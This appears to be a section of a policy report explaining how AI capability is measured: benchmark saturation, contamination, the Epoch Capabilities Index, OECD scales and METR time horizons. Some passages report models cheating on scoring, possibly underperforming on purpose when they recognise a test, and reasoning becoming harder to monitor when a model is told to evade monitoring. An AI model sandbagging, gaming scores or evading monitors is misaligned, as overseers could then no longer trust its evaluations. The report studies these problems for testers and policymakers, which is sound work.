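One model can therefore get several scores on the same benchmark. An Epoch AI study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that popular software packages for running benchmarks worded their prompts differently and used different settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Depending on the configuration, the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond. Agents' scores are even more sensitive to the setup, because agents depend on a scaffold, the software that controls them and gives them tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, changing only the scaffold moved scores by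 up to 11 percentage points.

Tools also make a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam when Artificial Analysis tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a rival model, lists the same Claude model at 63.8% with tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that rankings often mix results from the full exam and the text-only part. An official comparing scores from different testers should first ask what settings each used.

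### How quickly benchmarks saturate

AI models have nearly reached the highest score they can realistically get on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, and AI companies have stopped reporting their results on it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

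Newer benchmarks have moved faster. The table combines the figures in the United Nations panel's report with scores that OpenAI published later in 2026.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | July 2026 report | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 36% (2023) | About 95% | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45%, after 16 months | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath | 19% (January 2025) | 88% | 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part (GPT-6 Astra) |

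The latest rise on Humanity's Last Exam looks larger than it was, because the models in OpenAI's table could use tools. The 55.5% that Artificial Analysis reports for Claude Fable 5 is probably a fairer comparison with the panel's 45%, and it still implies a gain of about ten points within a few months. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 41 private problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a score of 97.6%.

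FrontierMath also shows how unreliable a difficult test's answer key can be. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, which together made up 42% of the total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

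So the original FrontierMath ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much of the mathematics they could do. The United Nations panel's figure of 88% probably comes from the corrected version, because that score would have been very hard to reach with so many faulty problems. If the 19% comes from the original, part of the rise is due to repairs to the test.

#### Measuring saturation

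In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from highly cited papers, and kept those with clear scoring rules and current leaderboards. They also added less common types, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top scores.

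By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. To measure this, they take the gap between the best score (*s₁*) and the fifth-best (*s₅*), and divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce:

*R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error*

*saturation index = exp(−R²)*

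The index is close to 1 when the top five models have almost the same score and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Larger tests normally have smaller standard errors, so a few very large benchmarks would have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore calculate the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions.

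In OpenAI's table, five models score between 93.7% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Using the square root of 198, about 14, as the number of questions gives a standard error of 8.3 percentage points, an *R* of 0.28 and an index of 0.93, which is very high saturation. Using all 198 questions lowers the standard error to 2.2 points and the index to 0.34, which is only moderate. Even then, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.3 points.

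Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on the square-root adjustment. When they varied it, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only about a fifth stayed in the same category out of five. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum, so a benchmark on which five models all scored 30% would count as saturated. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

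Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The other was size, with larger benchmarks being less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, in which having more questions reduces the standard error and so lowers the index.

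Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, but mainly because they were newer. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open answers made no meaningful difference. Tests written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping the questions private, but they had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the matter. A government commissioning its own test has reason to pay for expert authors, many questions and regular replacements.

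Saturation can also be good news. If the test was sound, saturation means that models have mastered the task. A government can then stop measuring that skill and spend the money on testing one where models still differ.

### What can make a score misleading

#### Contamination

OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest how much a model's score can rise when it has seen the test material in training. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen these vulnerabilities during training, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure may explain only part of the drop. A cyber-defence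 agency should still give more weight to the lower scores, because attackers using newly discovered vulnerabilities cannot rely on a model having seen them in training.

The usual protection against training on test questions is to keep them private, but somebody always has access to them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems. OpenAI's access cannot explain most of the recent progress, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on Tier 4 without it.

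Testers can also use questions that nobody has answered. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to its *AI in math*. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A solution can't leak into the training data before the problem is solved, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. But such a benchmark covers only a narrow kind of work.

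#### Weak match between the test and the concept

A score on a reasoning benchmark is useful only if the questions require reasoning. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley examined more than 440 benchmarks, and Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports that almost all had weaknesses that undermined claims based on them. According to Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without a clear, agreed definition. And 38% reused questions from existing tests or exams, which makes contamination more likely.

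Faulty marking can create the same mismatch. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working code. Scores could therefore stop rising while models continued to improve at programming. Benchmarks also have a more general bias, because testers prefer tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. As Lee points out, much of people's work is none of these, so benchmark performance can diverge further from performance at work.

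#### Companies choosing what to report

The 61 developer reports that Akhtar and colleagues reviewed used 190 different benchmarks, so a company can easily pick favourable ones. It can also pick favourable settings. OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score at any level of effort, which shows what the model can do at its best but not what an ordinary user will get. For ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar environments, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with its own software and changed two settings, and the model scored 99.9%. OpenAI states that the changes were not specific to the test, but the table does not show how much they added to the score.

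The same table includes results unfavorable to OpenAI, such as GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, well below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%. Selective reporting is thus a matter of degree, but developers still have an incentive to do it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, lists misaligned incentives and gamed results among the systemic flaws of AI testing. Independent testing is the best remedy, especially when testers publish their records. Epoch AI, for example, lets anyone read the models' full answers on the benchmarks it runs itself.

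#### Models that recognise a test

The problems described so far mostly make models look better than they are, but a model that recognises a test can also make itself look weaker. The United Nations panel warns that such a model might temporarily underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on its own or because somebody instructed it to. A model that scores low on a test of cyberattack skills may therefore lack the skill or may be holding back. A high score is easier to interpret, since a model cannot fake a working attack on a fresh target.

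Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The panel considers this approach promising as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was explicitly told to evade monitoring. However, the model still seemed to struggle to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A government that relies on dangerous-capability tests should therefore ask how the testers checked for underperformance.

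### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can measure both GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, because a test of the right difficulty for one is too easy or too hard for the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the scores of models that were tested on several of them.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%:

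*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. Model A scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. In the formula, 73% corresponds to *α(C − D)* = 1, so A is 10 points above the easier benchmark, at 140. A score of 27% corresponds to −1, so the harder benchmark is 10 points above A, at 150. Model B takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it at 160. The formula predicts that B would score 95% on the easier benchmark.

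| | Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 140) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (capability 160) | 95% (predicted) | 73% |

The two models are 20 points apart on the index. Their scores differ by 46 percentage points on the harder benchmark but by only 22 on the easier one, where B is close to the maximum. Someone who looked only at the easier benchmark would underestimate B's lead.

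WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models of similar capability, but WeirdML stays useful for longer as models improve.

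*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on 1,324 scores from 179 models. Estimated capabilities rose steadily over time even though the statistical model used no data on release dates or compute, which is good evidence that the trend does not come from an assumption in the method. The estimates also tracked time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, more closely than scores on most individual benchmarks did.

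#### What the index leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. On a software benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, but they did worse on one that involved images. Some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. An agency worried about one kind of capability should use the index for that field when there is one.

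The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Small differences may also be noise. In an Epoch AI table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 with an interval from about 152 to 163, much wider than the two-point gap between the leading models in September. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every model and makes it easier to compare two models directly.

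Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The index may therefore understate how far behind these models are, and a government that used it to estimate when a dangerous capability will spread could predict too early a date. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index, so as benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones to place the newest models.

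### Whether progress has accelerated

Researchers can use a scale that covers several years to test whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this using the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted the curves to earlier results, checked how well each predicted later ones, and repeated this as they added more data. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

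Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on the ECI has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take 40 months at 6 points a year and about 17 months at 14.

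WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

The three positive results overlap, because several of the mathematics benchmarks also feed into the ECI. They also come mainly from programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, which makes the tasks easy to measure and well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such checks. The results therefore do not give a ministry sufficient grounds to expect legal advice or social care to change as fast as these indices.

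The shape of the curve also matters for planning. Two straight lines mean that a new training method raised the speed of progress once, and a government can plan for the new speed. Plans based on today's rate will fall behind if the curve keeps bending upwards. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the analysis supports a clear speed-up since 2024 but cannot rule out a further speed-up.

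### The OECD's scales of human ability

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are for readers without technical training, such as ministers, to whom an index value of 166 means little. They compare AI with people, rather than models with one another, on nine abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, learning and memory, critical thinking (including about one's own thinking), social interaction, vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. More than 50 experts developed the indicators over five years, and the OECD published them as a trial version.

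Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability. The experts rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. They awarded a level only if AI performed robustly and reliably at it. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the experts used benchmarks and competitions where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, particularly for social interaction and creativity.

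The scales should last longer than most benchmarks because human abilities change little, and a labour ministry can compare the scales directly with the demands of an occupation. They are much less precise than the ECI, since AI can improve a lot within one level. Some scales also compare AI with the average person and others with experts, which the OECD lists among the faults it wants to correct.

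The age of the ratings is the more serious problem for a policymaker. The experts settled them in November 2024, and an OECD paper of February 2026 still used them. When the ratings were settled, the best reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, o1-mini, scored about 137 on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 156 in February 2026. That gap is almost as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A ministry that used the ratings that month to decide which workers needed retraining would have missed nearly all the progress from reasoning models. AI may have improved less in manipulation and robotics than in language or problem solving, but the old ratings could not show which scales were still accurate.

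The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, followed by regular reviews of new benchmark results. It also planned to start a monthly expert survey in 2026 on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover. Such a survey could shorten the delay most for social interaction and creativity, where experts have few test results to rely on. Until a scale has a newer rating, a ministry can check how much the ECI has risen since the last one and treat a large rise as a reason to ask experts again.

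## Time horizons and performance in real work

A time horizon expresses a model's capability in hours of skilled human work, at a stated success rate that is usually 50%. This makes it easier to understand than an index value of 166 and more precise than a five-level scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced the measure in March 2025. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person non-profit in Berkeley, California, funded mainly by private philanthropies. It accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models. Those companies now compete for position on METR's chart of time horizons, and the OECD extrapolates from it in its scenarios for 2030.

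### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has six steps.

1. Staff collect tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear test of success that software can apply.
2. Skilled people do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses an estimate.
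3. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which it exploited a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them.
4. Analysts fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, every doubling counts equally: going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen.
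5. They read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
6. They plot these lengths against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie along a straight line, time horizons are growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

The checks in the third step matter because models cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

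The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, then

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))*

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an imaginary model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, the formula gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
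|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours, 24 minutes or 36 seconds, depending on how reliable it has to be.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, though it is often taken to mean that the model can work on its own for two hours. Models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the problem. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, since someone who already knew the project would often need much less time.

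A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails.

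### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of the year the newest models could do all but a few of the 170 tasks in the original suite, so in January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with their intervals.

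| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% between the original task suite and version 1.1, although the model had not changed. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from the beginning of January, gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes, and by the end of the month the estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes. The longer tasks in version 1.1 made the estimates more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

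Older models mostly moved down and newer ones up, which made growth look faster. How much faster depends on where the trend line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR did not rerun the oldest models and used the old estimates for them in both. The doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. If it is quoted without the years it covers, it could be anything from three months to more than six.

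Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR called the estimate "extremely noisy". Analysts need plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and the model failed too few of the tasks in the suite. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis can affect the estimate. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are thin. Fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The 12-hour estimate probably includes this correction, because Lee was writing a month after it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

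METR needed harder tasks and presented results on them in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) described the horizon less precisely as about a work week, which at 40 hours is about 50% longer than METR's figure.

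The time horizons of one hour and 27 hours, 20 months apart, come from different sets of tasks, although the doubling time they imply, about four months, is close to METR's estimates. METR already suspected that the tasks it added for version 1.1 came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The November suite differs more from the original, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Human times are also less certain for long tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same tasks, as METR did for the 14 models in January.

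### What the doubling time means for planning

If a horizon of *H* hours doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

*H × 2^(m/d)*

A time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks, if it doubled every 3.6 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

Suppose that the cyber-defence agency in the earlier example, where hospitals and water companies need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, is worried about attacks that would take a skilled person a month, or around 170 hours. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models would reach a 50% chance of success on such a task after almost 19 months, and a replacement started now would finish just in time. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach that level in under ten months, leaving the hospitals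 and water companies exposed for more than eight months. An agency that does not know which rate will hold should start now or look for protection that it can install faster.

Both calculations assume that growth continues at a constant rate beyond the range that anyone has measured. Extending the measurements will be expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 270 hours each would require 27,000 hours of skilled work, more than 13 years for one full-time employee. Time horizons may therefore become harder to measure when governments most want to know them.

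### Objections to the measure

#### Unrealistic tasks and few human testers

Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that too few people have done them to give reliable estimates of how long they take humans. People use the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a set of software tasks and the times of the contractors who attempted them.

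METR accepts much of this criticism. On its time horizons page, it calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, which tends to involve other people and have goals that no program can score. In the original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the study's lead author, stressed how imprecise the estimates are and how much horizons differ between domains. The disagreement is mostly about whether the trend is informative despite these faults.

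*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that the human time for each task is known exactly. It accounted for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried and tasks whose human times METR had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

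Such an error can leave the trend unchanged because the scale is logarithmic. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the line on the chart moves up without changing its slope. For the cyber-defence agency, a level that was wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move the expected date by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the chart would understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

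#### The 50% threshold

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to the alarm over the result for Claude Mythos Preview. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart that requires only 50% success does not address it. Some commentators had said that the new model broke the chart because it could do nearly all the tasks. Marcus replied that there was still plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks if the required success rate was 80% or 95%. He also objected that the chart covers only software tasks of a day or two, whereas engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

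The success threshold makes a big difference to the measured horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. METR publishes both figures but not a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher thresholds. If that holds, a stricter threshold only delays the date at which a model can do a given task. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a fourfold gap between the two horizons amounts to a delay of about seven months.

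Which success threshold a government should use depends on how serious a failure would be. A criminal who tries to break into a thousand companies does well if half the attempts succeed, so the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide for cyber defence and may even be too strict. For a tax office that wants to automate assessments, an 80% success rate would be far too low unless someone could easily check each result.

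#### Data from inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons with how well models do real work at the companies that built them. OpenAI had published success rates for tasks of different lengths inside the company, and Google had released similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict.

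This is the most serious of the objections, because the work was real and in a field where AI is supposed to be strongest. But the size of the gap depends on how Naam measured it. The long estimates are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR measured four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Newer models would widen those gaps, but nobody has measured by how much using the same method.

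The gap also shrinks at a lower success rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two ranges crosses 50% at around 2.2 hours, about a twelfth of 27 hours. Part of the difference was expected, because METR's testers come to a task without background knowledge, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The same curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, in line with Naam's figure. So success seems to fall more gradually with task length in real work than in METR's tests, since agents fail at a fair number of short assignments but complete some long ones.

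Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its improvement might be overstated because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could also explain slow growth. If staff delegate harder work as they come to trust the models, the success rate for a given length of task will rise more slowly than the models improve. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, so it is worth keeping one alongside company data.

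Naam could say little about Anthropic because it has released less detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does examine the company, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A department that chose between them by their index scores could have ended up with a much weaker assistant for this kind of work.

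The models failed in ways that automatic scoring rarely catches. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about having one model check another's reports. They did better on more clearly defined tasks, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation, so the scores may not apply to work in a court or a hospital. This limitation matters less for the gap between two models with nearly the same index score, because both did the same tasks.

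METR has found a similar pattern in its own tests, where agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting software check whether it works. The November update included several tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but there is no equivalent of the 27-hour figure for those tasks. Automatic rewards work for coding and mathematics but are hard to apply to choosing a research project, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

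#### Trials of developer productivity

The tests so far measure what a model can do alone. An employer or a finance ministry may care more about how much faster people work when they use one, and the best way to find out is a randomised trial.

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, because the trial covered a small group who knew their projects extremely well and used tools that are now long out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is of more lasting interest, because it is a reason to be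 suspicious of the answers to common surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and published a progress report in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, which was a problem METR had not faced before. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial would have missed much of the benefit. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect. METR considered the data too unreliable and decided to redesign the experiment.

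One way around the problem is to let everybody use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot with one task, and it compared two models with each other, so it does not measure the total benefit of using AI. Governments could still copy the design. For example, a ministry could run the same kind of trial with its own caseworkers whenever it considered paying for a better model, without denying any of them AI.

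### How growth differs between kinds of work

Time horizons in software have drawn most of the attention, but METR has also measured them in other fields. Most showed similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were comparable to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons at any one time to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

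Driving is the clearest exception to the common growth rate. In METR's 2025 comparison, the horizon of Tesla's driving software grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling roughly every 20 months. Over three years, that multiplies a horizon by 3.5, while a seven-month doubling time multiplies it by 35. A transport ministry that applied software's growth rate to driving would expect driverless vehicles far too early.

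Success rates also vary widely within a single workplace. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. This last task is programming, the kind of work with the longest time horizons. Even a ministry interested only in programming jobs therefore cannot get its answer from METR's chart.

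### Using a time horizon in a decision

The growth rate is the most dependable part of METR's results. It has held up under reanalysis, and every version shows that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown severalfold each year since 2024. This growth justifies frequent reviews of any policy that depends on what AI can do with code. A review every two years would be too slow, because task length would grow about a hundredfold in that time at a 3.6-month doubling time, and more than tenfold even at seven months.

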